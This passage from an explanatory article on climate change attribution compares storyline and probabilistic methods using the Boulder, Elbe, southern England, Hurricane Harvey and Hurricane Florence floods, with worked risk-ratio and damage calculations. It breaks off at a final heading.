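They first checked where the moisture came from. Using a reconstruction of the week's weather, they traced the air over Colorado back up to ten days and added up the water that had evaporated into it along the way. Most of the moisture came from the Gulf of Mexico, whereas Trenberth and colleagues had inferred from satellite images that it came from the Pacific. The Pacific coast was a natural guess because it is the usual source of September rain in the region.

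The difference affects the storyline argument because a mistake about the source could nearly double the expected human contribution to the moisture. According to Eden and colleagues, the Gulf has warmed about 0.8 times as much as the global average in summer, and the coastal Pacific about 1.5 times as much. Air can hold 7% more vapour for each degree it warms, so with 1 °C of global warming, the air over the Gulf could hold about 6% more vapour and the air over the coastal Pacific about 10% more.

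To estimate frequency, they took the wettest day and the wettest five days of each year, in any season, at 116 weather stations on the plains and along the edge of the mountains. They left out 2013 so that the flood would not influence the trend. They fitted a statistical distribution of extremes that shifts with global temperature, and used it to compare the climates of 1915 and 2013. They did the same with two climate models, and with one of them also compared simulations with and without human influence. The table gives the risk ratios for rain as heavy as in 2013, with 95% ranges.

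| Method | Wettest day | Wettest five days |
|---|---|---|
| Weather stations, 2013 compared with 1915 | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.9 (1.1 to 4.1) |
| EC-Earth model, 2013 compared with 1915 | 0.92 to 1.94 | 0.87 to 1.92 |
| HadGEM3-A model, 2013 compared with 1915 | 0.88 to 2.34 | 0.62 to 2.23 |
| HadGEM3-A model, with and without human influence | No change | 0.72 (0.25 to 1.22) |

Eden and colleagues concluded that extreme one-day rain had become modestly more likely, but they could not detect a change in five-day rain. For both, the combined estimate of the increase in rainfall was smaller than the 6 to 7% they expected from the air's greater capacity for water vapour. They inferred that considering only heat and moisture would have overestimated the increase in risk.

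The station records alone do not establish this. The amount of rain in extreme five-day events rose by 4.8%, with a range of 1.0% to 13.7%, which includes the expected 6 to 7%. The lower combined estimate depends on the models, whose grids are too coarse to represent the mountains properly. The event class also includes every kind of heavy rain in every season, so a small change in its frequency is compatible with a large effect on one storm.

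The choice of event class also helps to explain why two probabilistic studies of the same flood could reach different conclusions. The station records suggest that extreme five-day rain has become more common over the whole year, whereas GEOS-5 suggests it has become less common in September. Both could be true, although the studies also differ in their data and thresholds.

### Whether the two results contradict each other

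The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued in *Climate Change Attribution* (2018) that neither approach is right or wrong in any absolute sense, because each answers a different research question. They applied this idea to Boulder in a lecture they published in 2019. They compare the questions by writing out each one with all the answers that would count as a reply to it.

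The storyline question about Boulder is whether climate change made the flood more severe, less severe or neither, other things being equal. Trenberth's team answered that it made the flood more severe. The probabilistic question is whether climate change raised, lowered or did not affect the risk of that class of event. Hoerling's team answered that it lowered the risk. *Values in Models and Attribution methods for Climate Change in Extreme Events*, a later set of lecture slides by Lloyd, Shepherd and colleagues, lists the 30% figure from Pall and colleagues as another answer to the storyline question, reached by a combination of methods.

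Deaths from horse kicks in the 19th-century Prussian cavalry show how both kinds of answer can be correct. Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, recall that the yearly number of these deaths closely followed the distribution statisticians expect of rare chance events. An army interested in the total could reasonably treat the deaths as chance. Yet each death involved a particular horse and a particular man, and the commanding officer could probably have told the family what might have prevented it.

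So the two original results do not contradict each other. Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019), in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, call Boulder a paradigmatic case of an "apparent conflict" between the approaches. Shepherd's division of the risk ratio into two factors shows what would have to be true for both to hold. If the risk ratio of 0.56 from Hoerling's team and the conditional risk ratio of 2.0 from Pall's team described the same event class, then

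change in the frequency of the weather pattern = 0.56 / 2.0 = 0.28

Warming would have doubled the chance that the pattern caused a flood, while making the pattern itself 72% less common. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and use different thresholds, and heavy rain in Colorado can also come from other weather patterns. Neither team measured whether this pattern has become rarer.

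Separating the questions does not resolve the factual disagreements. The Pacific and the Gulf of Mexico cannot both have been the main source of the moisture, and the decline in September rain is either real or a fault of one coarse model. Some of the original wording also went beyond what the methods could support. Hoerling and colleagues wrote that climate change had not made the extreme rain "more intense", but they were comparing the heaviest 1% of totals in two periods, not the 2013 storm with the same storm in a cooler climate. According to the newspaper headline, climate change was not to blame for these particular floods, but the underlying study had estimated only how often heavy September rain occurs.

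## Floods in which warming may have changed the circulation

Nobody measured whether warming had made the weather pattern behind the Boulder flood rarer. Friederike Otto and other advocates of the probabilistic approach argue that leaving this out can mislead, and they point to floods for which researchers have estimated the whole change in risk. A change in circulation seems to have cancelled the effect of extra moisture in Germany in 2013 and added to that effect in southern England in January 2014.

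### Four days of rain over the Elbe and Danube

Between 30 May and 2 June 2013, three successive low-pressure systems moved into central Europe from the east and stalled against the Alps. Some places received a normal month's rain in a day or two. A cold, wet spring had already saturated the ground, and the snow was melting late. The Elbe and Danube flooded severely.

Schaller, Otto and colleagues (2014), in *The Heavy Precipitation Event of May–June 2013 in the Upper Danube*, studied the wettest four days of May and June, averaged separately over the upper basins of the Elbe and the Danube. They left out July and August, when heavier rain can fall but the soil absorbs more of it. Rainfall records from 1950 to 2012 showed a downward trend in the Elbe basin and an upward trend in the Danube basin, neither of them statistically significant.

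They also ran a climate model on volunteers' computers, simulating 2013 many times with the actual conditions and many times without human influence. Nobody knows exactly how much warming has changed sea temperatures in each region, so they created 25 counterfactual climates, each by subtracting a different estimate of the change. Extreme rain was heavier than in the actual climate in about half of them and lighter in about half. Schaller and colleagues found no evidence that climate change had made such rain more or less likely.

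In *The attribution question* (2016), Otto and colleagues compared the Elbe result with the effect of extra moisture alone. The region had warmed by about 0.9 °C in that season. At 7% per degree, the air could hold about 6% more vapour, and they expected rainfall to increase in proportion. The rarest rainfall totals differ little in size, so adding 6% to every storm would have turned a 1-in-200-year rainfall into a 1-in-120-year one. The commentary describes the 6% as an increase in the likelihood of such rain, but it must mean the amount, because going from 1 in 200 to 1 in 120 is a 67% increase in likelihood.

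In the simulations of the whole change, the chance of the rainfall stayed at 1 in 200, with a 90% range from 1 in 144 to 1 in 413. Since 1 in 120 lies outside that range, Otto and colleagues concluded that the circulation had played an important role.

### Splitting the risk ratio

The size of that role follows from Shepherd's division of the risk ratio into the change in the frequency of the circulation and the conditional risk ratio. For the Elbe, moisture alone gives a conditional risk ratio of 200/120, or about 1.67. The overall risk ratio is 1, so

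change in the frequency of the circulation = 1 / 1.67 ≈ 0.6

Weather capable of producing such rain would have become 40% less common, a factor of 0.6, with a range of 0.29 to 0.83 from the simulations.

The circulation factor of 0.6 is what remains after allowing for moisture. Schaller and colleagues did not report how often stalled low-pressure systems occurred with and without warming, and the factor includes any error in the assumption that rain increases as fast as the air's capacity for vapour. If warming added only 3% to the rain from such a storm, the conditional risk ratio would be roughly 1.3 and the circulation factor about 0.8. If it added much more than 6%, as simulations of the Boulder storm suggest it can, the circulation factor would be below 0.6.

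Shepherd's two factors are enough only if almost all the heavy rain falls under one kind of circulation. If other kinds of weather also bring it, the formula needs a third factor. Yiou, Jézéquel and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical framework for conditional extreme event attribution*, derived it from Bayes' rule. If E is the heavy rain, C the circulation that usually brings it, and P0 and P1 are probabilities without and with warming, the factor is

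P0(C given E) / P1(C given E)

The third factor equals 1 when the share of heavy rain that falls under C is the same in both climates. Suppose that share drops from 90% without warming to 75% with it, because other weather patterns have started to bring heavy rain too. The third factor is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and multiplying only the first two factors would give a result a sixth too low. Researchers also have to decide how closely a pattern must resemble the observed one to count as C. Yiou and colleagues tried both a broad weather type and a close match to the observed sequence of pressure maps.

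### Direct and total effects

Warming can affect rainfall by adding heat and moisture to whatever weather occurs, and it may also change which weather occurs. Probabilistic studies let the circulation respond to warming, so they estimate the total effect of both. Storyline studies hold the circulation fixed and estimate only the direct effect of warming on the weather that occurred.

A change can have a direct effect but no total effect. Suppose a town resurfaces a road so that tyres grip it better. There are fewer crashes at any given speed, but drivers respond by going faster, and the number of crashes stays the same. An engineer who compares the two surfaces at 50 km/h and reports that the new one is safer is correct, and so are the police when they report that crashes have not declined.

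Shepherd's lecture slides, *Storyline Approach to Extreme Event Characterization*, relate storylines to Judea Pearl's causal networks, in which each variable depends on its immediate causes. Imposing the observed circulation cuts any link from warming to the circulation but leaves the others intact, including the one from warming to local temperature and moisture.

A storyline study therefore misses less when it fixes less of the weather. Shepherd describes simulations of the extreme rain at Krymsk, in southern Russia, in 2012 that constrained only the large-scale circulation. Smaller air movements could respond, and the storm system that caused the rain formed only when the Black Sea was warmer than a certain threshold. The direct effect in that study included a change in local winds as well as the extra moisture.

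### The objection to fixing the circulation

Otto and colleagues object that the direct effect is usually the wrong thing to report, whether the aim is to assign blame or to plan rebuilding. They argue that if each storm brings more rain, but changes in the winds make storms so much rarer that floods decline, it would be confusing to blame climate change even partly for a flood.

They illustrate this with three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a very simple chaotic system. To represent warming, they add a constant push to the equations. Over a long run, the push makes extreme high values of one variable, X, less frequent. They then start new runs without the push shortly before an extreme occurs, too late for the overall pattern to change. The extremes are weaker in these runs, so the push strengthened these particular extremes even though it makes extremes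 rarer overall.

Three equations can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in the atmosphere. Otto and colleagues give a general reason to expect it. The most extreme events tend to occur when natural and human influences work together, so removing any one influence will probably weaken the event, whether or not that influence makes such events more likely. This is part of a broader criticism that storylines are biased towards finding an influence. As a simple check, Shepherd suggests also changing the conditions in the opposite direction. Gary Lackmann did this for Hurricane Sandy and found that the storm would have been slightly weaker in the climate of 1900 and substantially stronger in that of 2100. If it had weakened in both cases, the likely explanation would have been that any change disrupts a rare combination of conditions.

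The objection is convincing for planning, since a town's flood defences have to cope with however many floods arrive. It is less convincing for blame, as the Elbe figures show when applied to a hypothetical 100,000 years. Without warming, a 1-in-200-year rainfall occurs 500 times in that period. Suppose warming removes 40% of the weather patterns that could cause it, preventing 200 of those events and leaving 300. Extra moisture then raises the number by two thirds, from 300 back to 500.

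The risk ratio is 1 and the FAR is 0, yet 200 of the 500 events in the warmer climate would not have reached the threshold without the extra moisture. The people flooded in those events would be right to attribute their floods to warming. Warming also prevented 200 other floods. Because warming causes some events and prevents others, this example violates the monotonicity assumption that Hannart and colleagues used to equate the FAR with the probability that a cause was necessary. The FAR of 0 is therefore only a lower bound on that probability, which is actually 40%.

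Otto and colleagues also cite Australian cases in which the circulation appears to dominate. In the southwest of Western Australia, winter rainfall has declined although the sea has warmed, which alone would suggest more rain. Researchers link the decline mainly to human-caused changes in circulation. Another study found that human influence had raised the risk of extremely high winter pressure over southern Australia by at least 70%. High pressure there keeps rain-bearing weather systems from moving inland.

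### Southern England in January 2014

A change in circulation can also increase the risk of a flood, and a storyline study will then understate the total effect. In the winter of 2013–14, a strong jet stream, the band of fast winds high in the atmosphere, steered one Atlantic storm after another across southern England. The Radcliffe Observatory in Oxford, where measurements go back to 1767, had its wettest January and wettest winter. The rain was remarkable mainly for how long it lasted, and no five-day total broke a record. Insured losses came to £451 million.

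Schaller, Kay and colleagues, in *Human influence on climate in the 2014 Southern England winter floods* (2016), analysed 134,354 simulations of that winter, again run on volunteers' computers. Of these, 17,367 used the actual conditions, and the rest removed human influence, using 11 estimates of how warming had changed sea temperatures. They estimated that human influence had increased the risk of once-in-100-years January rainfall by 43%, with a range from no change to a 164% increase. Otto and colleagues put the corresponding increase in the amount of rain at only about 4%.

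The circulation changed as well. In the zonal regime, the jet stream runs strongly eastward across the North Atlantic towards Europe. January 2014 had 26 days of this pattern, the most in any January since 1871. In the simulations, a January with 24 such days occurred once in 151 years without human influence and once in 113 years with it. Extremely low pressure northwest of Scotland, which goes with heavy rain in southern England, became 55% more likely, with a range from no change to more than 120%.

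Schaller and colleagues used this pressure as a simple index of the circulation to divide the added risk between circulation and moisture. They gave more weight to counterfactual simulations with pressures typical of the actual climate, until the weighted set had the same distribution of pressures as the actual simulations, and then counted extreme rainfall again. The weighting increased the risk, and they attributed that increase to circulation. The remaining gap between the weighted set and the actual climate represents the effect of heat and moisture. About one third of the added risk came from circulation and two thirds from heat and moisture.

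These shares are rounded, but they allow a comparison with the Elbe. A 43% increase turns a 1-in-143-year rainfall into a 1-in-100-year one. If the circulation supplied a third of the increase, the rainfall would have occurred once in about 125 years with the actual circulation but without the extra heat and moisture. The two factors are then 143/125 for the circulation and 125/100 for heat and moisture:

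1.43 ≈ 1.14 × 1.25

A storyline study that held the circulation fixed would find that the risk of such rain rose by about 25%, compared with a total increase of 43%.

Pressure at a single point is a crude summary of the winds over an ocean, but a method that uses whole flow patterns gives a similar division. *Attribution of human-induced dynamical and thermodynamical contributions in extreme weather events* matches these patterns between simulations with and without human influence, and reports that about a third of the increase in the amount of January rain came from circulation. The agreement suggests that the single pressure index was adequate for dividing the change. Both methods start from simulations driven by assumed sea temperatures, so neither can confirm that those temperatures are right.

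### How far the result depends on the sea

The wide range around the 43% comes mainly from differences among the 11 estimates of how warming has changed the sea. Across these estimates, the change in extreme rainfall correlated about equally with the amount of global warming (0.73) and with the change in the temperature contrast between the southern and northern parts of the North Atlantic (0.74). Atlantic storms draw their energy from such temperature differences.

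Human influence changed the risk of extreme rain least when the simulations used sea temperature changes from the climate model HadGEM2-ES. In that case, the counterfactual climate already had an unusually strong jet stream like the one in the actual simulations. The risk changed most with sea temperature changes from another model, CCSM4, where the counterfactual jet stream was not unusually strong. The figure of one third for the circulation comes from pooling all the counterfactual simulations, so it averages estimates that disagree about whether the circulation changed much at all.

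The effect is also smaller on damage than on rain. Schaller and colleagues used a model of the Thames to estimate that the risk of extreme river flow averaged over 30 days had increased by 21%, but the risk of an extreme daily peak by only 4%. Long successions of fast-moving storms raise the monthly rainfall total more than the total for the wettest few days, and warming has reduced the snowmelt that used to contribute to Thames floods. About 1,000 more properties were at risk in a 1-in-100-year flood, with a range from 4,000 fewer to 8,000 more. Because that range includes both a decrease and an increase, even the direction of the human influence is uncertain if the event is defined by the harm it did, as Otto and colleagues want.

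### The storyline reply

In 2015, Trenberth and colleagues had already dismissed simulated changes in circulation because such changes vary so much between runs and between models. They argued that even when researchers detect a human influence on the circulation in a model, the finding "cannot carry much weight". On this view, the Elbe result is a weak counterexample, because the circulation change that supposedly cancelled the moisture's effect may exist only in the model.

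Part of this criticism does not apply to the English study. Trenberth and colleagues accept that a very large set of simulations can reveal small changes in circulation, and with more than 130,000 simulations, the study's result is unlikely to be chance variation between runs. But all the runs used the same atmospheric model, and the results differed widely with the assumed sea temperatures. In the lecture slides, Shepherd says the study supports the storyline position, because the zonal regime became either no more frequent or very much more frequent depending on the sea temperatures, and this determined whether the flood risk was higher or lower.

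The rainfall records for the Elbe show no increase either. This is only weak evidence from outside the model, because 63 years of data can't reliably reveal a change in a 1-in-200-year event. The simulations also produced about 20% too much rain in the Elbe basin, an error more than three times the size of the 6% effect in question. A model with such an error can still respond correctly to warming, but Schaller and colleagues had no direct way to check whether theirs did.

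Otto and colleagues reply that many studies have shown that models capture the relevant processes, and that researchers refrain from attributing an event when a model proves unreliable. They recommend using several methods to find results that depend on one model. Comparing methods helps when their results differ, but models that share an error can still give the same wrong answer.

Shepherd defends the assumption of no change in circulation partly by arguing that leaving such a change out generally does little harm. For small changes, the percentage change in an event's probability is roughly the percentage change in the frequency of the circulation plus the percentage change in the event's probability given that circulation. Shepherd expects the first to be small compared with the second in general. Taken at face value, the results for the two floods don't fit this expectation. In England,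 the change in circulation contributed half as much as heat and moisture did, and for the Elbe it cancelled their effect completely.

Doubts about the models weaken the counterexamples, but they don't show that the circulation stayed the same. If nobody knows how the winds have changed, a storyline study can report only the direct effect, not the total. The National Academies noted in 2016 that circulation changes can strengthen or offset human influence. Shepherd therefore also suggests treating several possible circulation changes as separate storylines. For the Elbe, a researcher could report that the risk rose by 67% if the circulation didn't change, and stayed the same if the weather that brings such rain became 40% less frequent.

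## Rainfall and damage from Hurricane Harvey

For the floods in Germany and England, researchers estimated how warming had changed the risk or amount of heavy rain. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, some researchers also estimated how much of the damage warming had caused. One team attributed about $67 billion to climate change and another about $13 billion. Both teams included the climate scientist Michael Wehner, and both started from a total loss of $90 billion and the same published studies of the rainfall.

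### How much rain warming added

Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August as a Category 4 hurricane, the second-strongest category. *Quantitative attribution of climate effects on Hurricane Harvey's extreme rainfall in Texas* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that high pressure on either side of the storm then left it with almost no wind to steer it. It drifted near the coast for days and kept drawing moisture from the Gulf of Mexico. A weather station at Baytown, near Houston, measured 1,043 mm of rain in three days. More than 154,000 buildings and 600,000 cars flooded in the county around Houston. The storm directly killed at least 70 people, most of whom drowned.

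In *Attribution of extreme rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, August 2017*, van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues (2017) made a probabilistic estimate using the wettest three days of each year. They chose three days because most of Houston's rivers peaked at the end of the three wettest days. To have enough extremes, they included heavy rain of any origin, in any season, along the Gulf Coast from Texas to Florida. At 85 weather stations, such extremes had become 19% heavier and four times as likely since 1900. Two climate models gave rainfall increases of 17% and 8%, and the team rejected a third because it simulated extreme rain on this coast poorly. Their final figures average the observations and the two remaining models.

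These figures are extrapolations from much milder storms. Even in today's climate, van Oldenborgh and colleagues expect any given station to receive a rainfall total as high as Baytown's less than once in 9,000 years.

Risser and Wehner (2017), in *Attributable Human-Induced Changes in the Likelihood and Magnitude*, fitted a statistical distribution of extremes to seven-day rainfall totals from Texas weather stations, without using a climate model. They let the distribution shift with the carbon dioxide concentration and with El Niño, and analysed both a large area and a smaller, wetter one inside it. With this method, they could not rule out that something else that changed over the same decades caused part of the trend.

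Wang and colleagues took the storyline approach, starting a regional weather model from the observed conditions and feeding it the observed weather at its edges. They ran it 60 times, varying the grid size and the formulas for clouds and rain, and then 60 more times after removing the warming trends since 1980 from the sea and the air. The median of the first 60 runs was within 1% of the observed rainfall over southeast Texas. Without the warming trends, the median fell by 20%, so the actual conditions produced about 25% more rain than the cooler ones. Shepherd recommends also testing a change in the opposite direction, and when Wang and colleagues doubled the trends, the rainfall rose by 9%.

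The table gives the published estimates. The ranges in the first row allow for uncertainty in the observations and models. The range in the last row covers the middle half of the simulations.

| Method | Rain considered | Change in rainfall | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stations and two climate models | Three days, US Gulf Coast | 15% (8 to 19%) | 3 (1.5 to 5) |
| Texas weather stations, larger area | Seven days, more than 480 mm | 24% (likely at least 7%) | 5 (likely at least 1.4) |
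| Texas weather stations, wettest area | Seven days, more than 700 mm | 38% (likely at least 19%) | 9.6 (likely at least 3.5) |
| Storyline simulation | 26–29 August 2017, southeast Texas | About 20% (13 to 37%) | Not estimated |

Most of the best estimates are at least twice the roughly 7% increase that the Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives for the Gulf's warming of about 1 °C. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the same feedback from condensing vapour that Pall's team found in Colorado.

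The storyline simulation has no risk ratio because Wang and colleagues had to assume that Harvey would have occurred anyway. They also removed all the warming since 1980, some of which may be natural. The station records would reflect any change in how often storms stall, but nobody has shown that there is one. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues found no clear evidence that warming had made a storm like Harvey more likely to occur. Wang and colleagues searched one global model's projections for storms that stall over Texas as Harvey did. The number of these storms rose from about 2050 and fell after 2070, and they could not rule out natural variability as the cause.

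### Three quarters of $90 billion

In *The economic costs of Hurricane Harvey attributable to climate change* (2020), Frame, Wehner and colleagues multiplied the total loss by the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). The idea goes back to Allen's 2003 commentary. The Breakthrough Institute's critical article *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather* quotes the original argument that if past emissions have made a flood ten times as likely and the flood occurs, then 90% of the damage is attributable to those emissions.

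For the total loss, Frame and colleagues averaged an $85 billion estimate from two reinsurance companies and a $95 billion estimate from an international disaster database. They left out the US government's higher figure of $125 billion. For the risk ratio, they averaged the best estimate of van Oldenborgh's team and that of Risser and Wehner for the larger area:

risk ratio = (3 + 5) / 2 = 4

FAR = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

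attributable damage = 0.75 × $90 billion ≈ $67 billion

The lower ends of the two risk ratio estimates, 1.5 and 1.4, give a FAR of about a third and a cost of roughly $30 billion. The highest ratio from van Oldenborgh's team, 5, gives $72 billion.

Frame and colleagues compared their result with DICE, an economic model that estimates the cost of climate change from global temperature. At 1 °C of warming, its formula gives an annual loss of 0.267% of the world's output, or $213 billion. About a tenth of that, $21 billion, would fall on the United States. They estimated that climate change cost the country three times that annual amount through Harvey alone.

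They also wrote that, in principle, one should work out how damage to each kind of property depends on flooding, and compare the damage with and without climate change. They lacked the data for this, and argued that the simpler method was reasonable because damage rises roughly in proportion to the depth of the water. But that argument does not support using the FAR. If 19% more rain makes the water 19% deeper, and damage rises in proportion, warming accounts for 0.19/1.19 of the damage, or 16%.

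### The part of the flood that extra rain caused

Wehner and Sampson's *Attributable human-induced changes in the magnitude of flooding* (2021) made the comparison using a model of how water flows over land, which divides the city into 30-metre squares. With the observed rainfall, the model showed flooding in 78% of the places that had flooded, and wrongly showed it in 17% of those that had stayed dry. Wehner and Sampson then reduced the rain in the model and measured how much less land was under more than 20 cm of water, the depth at which homes typically start to suffer damage.

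Their calculation has four steps:

- The range from van Oldenborgh's team, 8% to 19%, has a midpoint of 13.5%. Averaging this with the 24% from Risser and Wehner gives about 19% more rain because of warming.
- To remove that increase, they divided the observed rainfall by 1.19, which leaves 84% of it.
- The flooded area was 14% larger with the observed rain than with the reduced rain. It grew by less than the rainfall because the land is uneven and some of the extra water only made existing floods deeper.
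- They assumed that property was spread evenly over the flooded area and that damage did not depend much on depth. Then 14% of $90 billion is about $13 billion.

The last step slightly overstates the result because it applies the 14%, an increase over the smaller flood expected without warming, to the $90 billion cost of the actual flood. Warming accounts for 0.14/1.14, or about 12%, of the actual flood, which comes to $11 billion.

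Wehner and Sampson call this a storyline study, but the 19% comes from studies that compare extreme rainfall in two climates without holding Harvey's circulation fixed. Using the 20% from Wang's storyline simulation gives almost the same cost, $14 billion. The gap between $67 billion and $13 billion therefore arises because the first estimate uses a change in frequency and the second a change in magnitude, and it has little to do with whether the circulation is fixed.

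Estimates of the damage due to climate change depend less on uncertainty about the rain than on whether they are calculated from the flooded area or from the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). Using the whole range of published rainfall estimates, Wehner and Sampson obtained $5 billion to $26 billion from the flooded area and $30 billion to $79 billion from the FAR.

### Why the sums differ

An invented example shows what each method measures. Suppose that in a few thousand years without warming, a city has three storms that each bring 840 mm of rain and one that brings 1,000 mm. Warming adds 19% to each, so the three smaller storms now bring 1,000 mm and the largest brings 1,190 mm. Four storms now reach 1,000 mm instead of one, so the risk ratio is 4 and the FAR is 0.75, as for Harvey.

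Suppose that a storm costs $79 billion at 840 mm, $90 billion at 1,000 mm and $101 billion at 1,190 mm. The four storms then cost $327 billion in total without warming and $371 billion with it, so warming adds $44 billion, or 12% of the total with warming. The FAR method attributes 75% of the damage to warming because it treats the three smaller storms as if they would have cost nothing without warming, when they would have cost $79 billion each.

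The FAR is the right share if smaller storms do no damage. Suppose a flood wall keeps out the water from any storm below 1,000 mm, and any larger storm causes $90 billion of damage. With warming, the city loses $90 billion four times instead of once, so three quarters of the total loss is due to warming. The FAR would also suit an insurance contract that pays a fixed sum whenever rainfall passes a set level.

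Brown (2023), in *When the fraction of attributable risk does not inform the impact*, similarly criticises the assumption that there is no harm below the threshold. For floods, droughts and other events that vary continuously in size, Brown recommends comparing the expected damage in the two climates across all sizes of event. This calculation gives 12% in the example without the wall.

Expected damage also depends on any change in the number of storms, which the $13 billion leaves out. If warming made hurricanes stall over Houston more often, the whole cost of each additional flood would count. Someone budgeting for future losses would want to include this, even though how warming affects atmospheric circulation is uncertain. It isn't needed to estimate how much worse warming made the 2017 flood.

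Wehner and Sampson consider their $13 billion estimate "entirely consistent" with the finding that warming had quadrupled the probability of a $90 billion hurricane loss in Texas, and they cite the reconciliation of the two Russian heatwave studies. But they think the extra flooded area is a more direct and intuitive measure of cost, and they call for a discussion of best practice because the two estimates have very different implications for policy. Their estimate is about 60% of the annual US cost that Frame and colleagues derived from DICE. They still consider that too much for a single storm if the economic models are right.

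A year later, Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues, including Frame and Wehner, made a more general criticism in *On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events to anthropogenic climate change* (2022). They argue that the FAR describes a class of events and is not generally suitable for calculating the harm from a single event. They name the Harvey study among those that misinterpreted the FAR, and recommend comparing the harm from events that are equally rare in the two climates.

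Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the example of 26 July 2006, when heat killed about 60 people in London. In their simulations of the present climate, a day with at least that many deaths occurs about once in four years. Without warming, a day that rare would have 50 deaths, so they attribute 10 of the 60 deaths to warming, with a range of 1 to 19. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for days with at least 60 deaths is between 0.37 and 0.5, and multiplying the 60 deaths by it would have attributed 22 to 30 of them to warming. They would still use the FAR where a system fails once harm passes some level, for example if 200 deaths in a day would overwhelm a city's health services.

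### Damage house by house

Flood damage to a house can also have a threshold. A flood that stops just below the doorstep may do little damage, but slightly more water can ruin the ground floor. *Social inequalities in climate change-attributed impacts of Hurricane Harvey* (Smiley, Noy and colleagues, 2022) uses Wehner and Sampson's flood maps to calculate the damage to each residential building in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. The calculation uses the building's type, its replacement value and the depth of the water.

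In the simulations where warming added 20% to the rain, 32% of the flooded homes would not have flooded without warming, which accounted for $2.4 billion (37%) of the $6.4 billion in residential damage. In those where warming added 38%, it accounted for 51% of the flooded homes and 58% of the damage.

These shares are far higher than the 14% that Wehner and Sampson used, even though the maps are the same. Part of the reason is probably that a measure of flooded area counts an empty field the same as a street of houses. The calculation for each building also accounts for damage increasing with depth. Wehner and Sampson acknowledged both simplifications, but thought correcting them was unlikely to close the gap with the FAR estimate. If the residential shares applied to the whole $90 billion, warming would account for about $33 billion or $52 billion. That is a large assumption, because the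 study did not cover cars, businesses or homes outside the county.

The maps can also show who suffered the extra damage, whereas the FAR is the same three quarters for every building. Smiley and colleagues found that the flooding due to warming disproportionately affected Latino neighbourhoods, especially poorer ones. About three quarters of the flooded residential properties were outside the official flood zone, where the rules did not require owners to buy flood insurance.

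## The overestimate for Hurricane Florence

The studies of Harvey's rainfall appeared months after the flood, but Wehner and three other researchers announced an estimate for Hurricane Florence on 12 September 2018, two days before it struck North Carolina. They said climate change would increase the storm's rainfall by more than 50%. When they later repeated the work with more simulations and corrected an error, the increase was about 5%. Both figures are storyline estimates for the same storm, from the same team and model.

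### Two forecasts of one storm

Weather forecasters run a model many times with small differences between runs, because a single run may go wrong by chance. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble. In forecast-based attribution, researchers make two of them:

1. They start the model from the observed state of the atmosphere and sea, and forecast the event several times.
2. They subtract an estimate of human-caused warming from the sea temperature, air temperature and moisture in that starting state, lower the greenhouse gases, and forecast the event again.
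3. They attribute the average difference between the two ensembles to climate change.

Kevin Reed's team described its setup in *Estimating the potential impact of climate change on Hurricane Florence* (Stony Brook University, 2018). The team used a climate model of the atmosphere, with grid cells about 28 km across over the North Atlantic, and made ten runs with human-caused warming and ten without it, varying three settings in the formulas for storm clouds. To decide how much warming to remove, they compared global simulations with and without human influence for the Septembers of 1996 to 2016. Removing that warming made the sea off the Carolinas about 0.75 °C cooler.

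Researchers forecast that climate change would make Hurricane Florence's rain over 50% heavier, make its diameter about 80 km larger, and keep its central pressure slightly lower for longer. They labelled the results experimental and noted that the increase in rain was much larger than the added heat and moisture alone would explain. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a sea 0.75 °C warmer would let the air above it hold only about 5% more.

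Colin Zarzycki, one of the team, called the simulations "very much proof of concept" in an interview for *Attributing the impact of climate change on Florence in near real time* (Snider, 2018). Much of the news coverage was less cautious. According to *Hurricane Florence's Rains May Be 50% Worse Thanks to Climate Change* (Parker, 2018), the rains could be "blamed squarely on climate change". Even if the forecast of 50% more rain had been right, warming would have supplied only a third of the total (0.5/1.5).

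The meteorologist Jeff Masters was more sceptical in Weather Underground's *Climate Change's Influence on Hurricane Florence* (2018). He thought the 50% figure needed scrutiny because it exceeded the 38% estimated for the wettest part of Harvey. Reed cited in reply earlier research in which extreme rain increased by over 60% for one degree of sea warming, so 50% looked high but not impossible. Masters found the claim about size less convincing, since models disagree on whether warming makes hurricanes larger.

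### The corrected estimate

Florence came ashore on 14 September as a Category 1 hurricane, then slowed down and rained on the Carolinas for days. The highest total was 836 mm, near Wilmington.

Reed, Stansfield and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasted attribution of the human influence on Hurricane Florence*, reused the starting time from the announcement and expanded each ensemble from 10 runs to 100. In 96 runs of each kind, the storm came ashore within 200 km of the actual landfall. For each of these runs, they measured the rain that fell over land within 200 km and 48 hours of that run's landfall. The table gives 95% ranges. The last column shows how much the result varied when they drew only ten runs of each kind from the larger ensembles.

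| Effect of climate change | Forecast | 96 runs of each kind | Ten runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rain over land | Over 50% | 4.9 ± 4.6% | −8.2 to 21.4% |
| Highest local rainfall | Not given separately | 3.8 ± 5.7% | −10.8 to 22.5% |
| Maximum diameter | About 80 km | 9.1 ± 6.1 km | −8.6 to 28.5 km |

The forecast overestimated the effect of climate change by a factor of about ten for rain and nine for diameter. It probably got the direction right, so it overstated a real influence rather than producing a false positive. But the new range for total rain barely excludes zero, and the range for the highest local rainfall includes it. These ranges also cover only random differences between runs, not errors in the model or in the estimated warming of the sea.

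The new estimate for rain is close to the 5% expected because warmer air can hold more water vapour, unlike most of the estimates for Harvey. Reed and colleagues also made ten runs in which they added warming instead of removing it, and the highest rainfall rose again. The result therefore passes a check that Shepherd recommends, which is to test the opposite change as well.

### Why the first figure was too high

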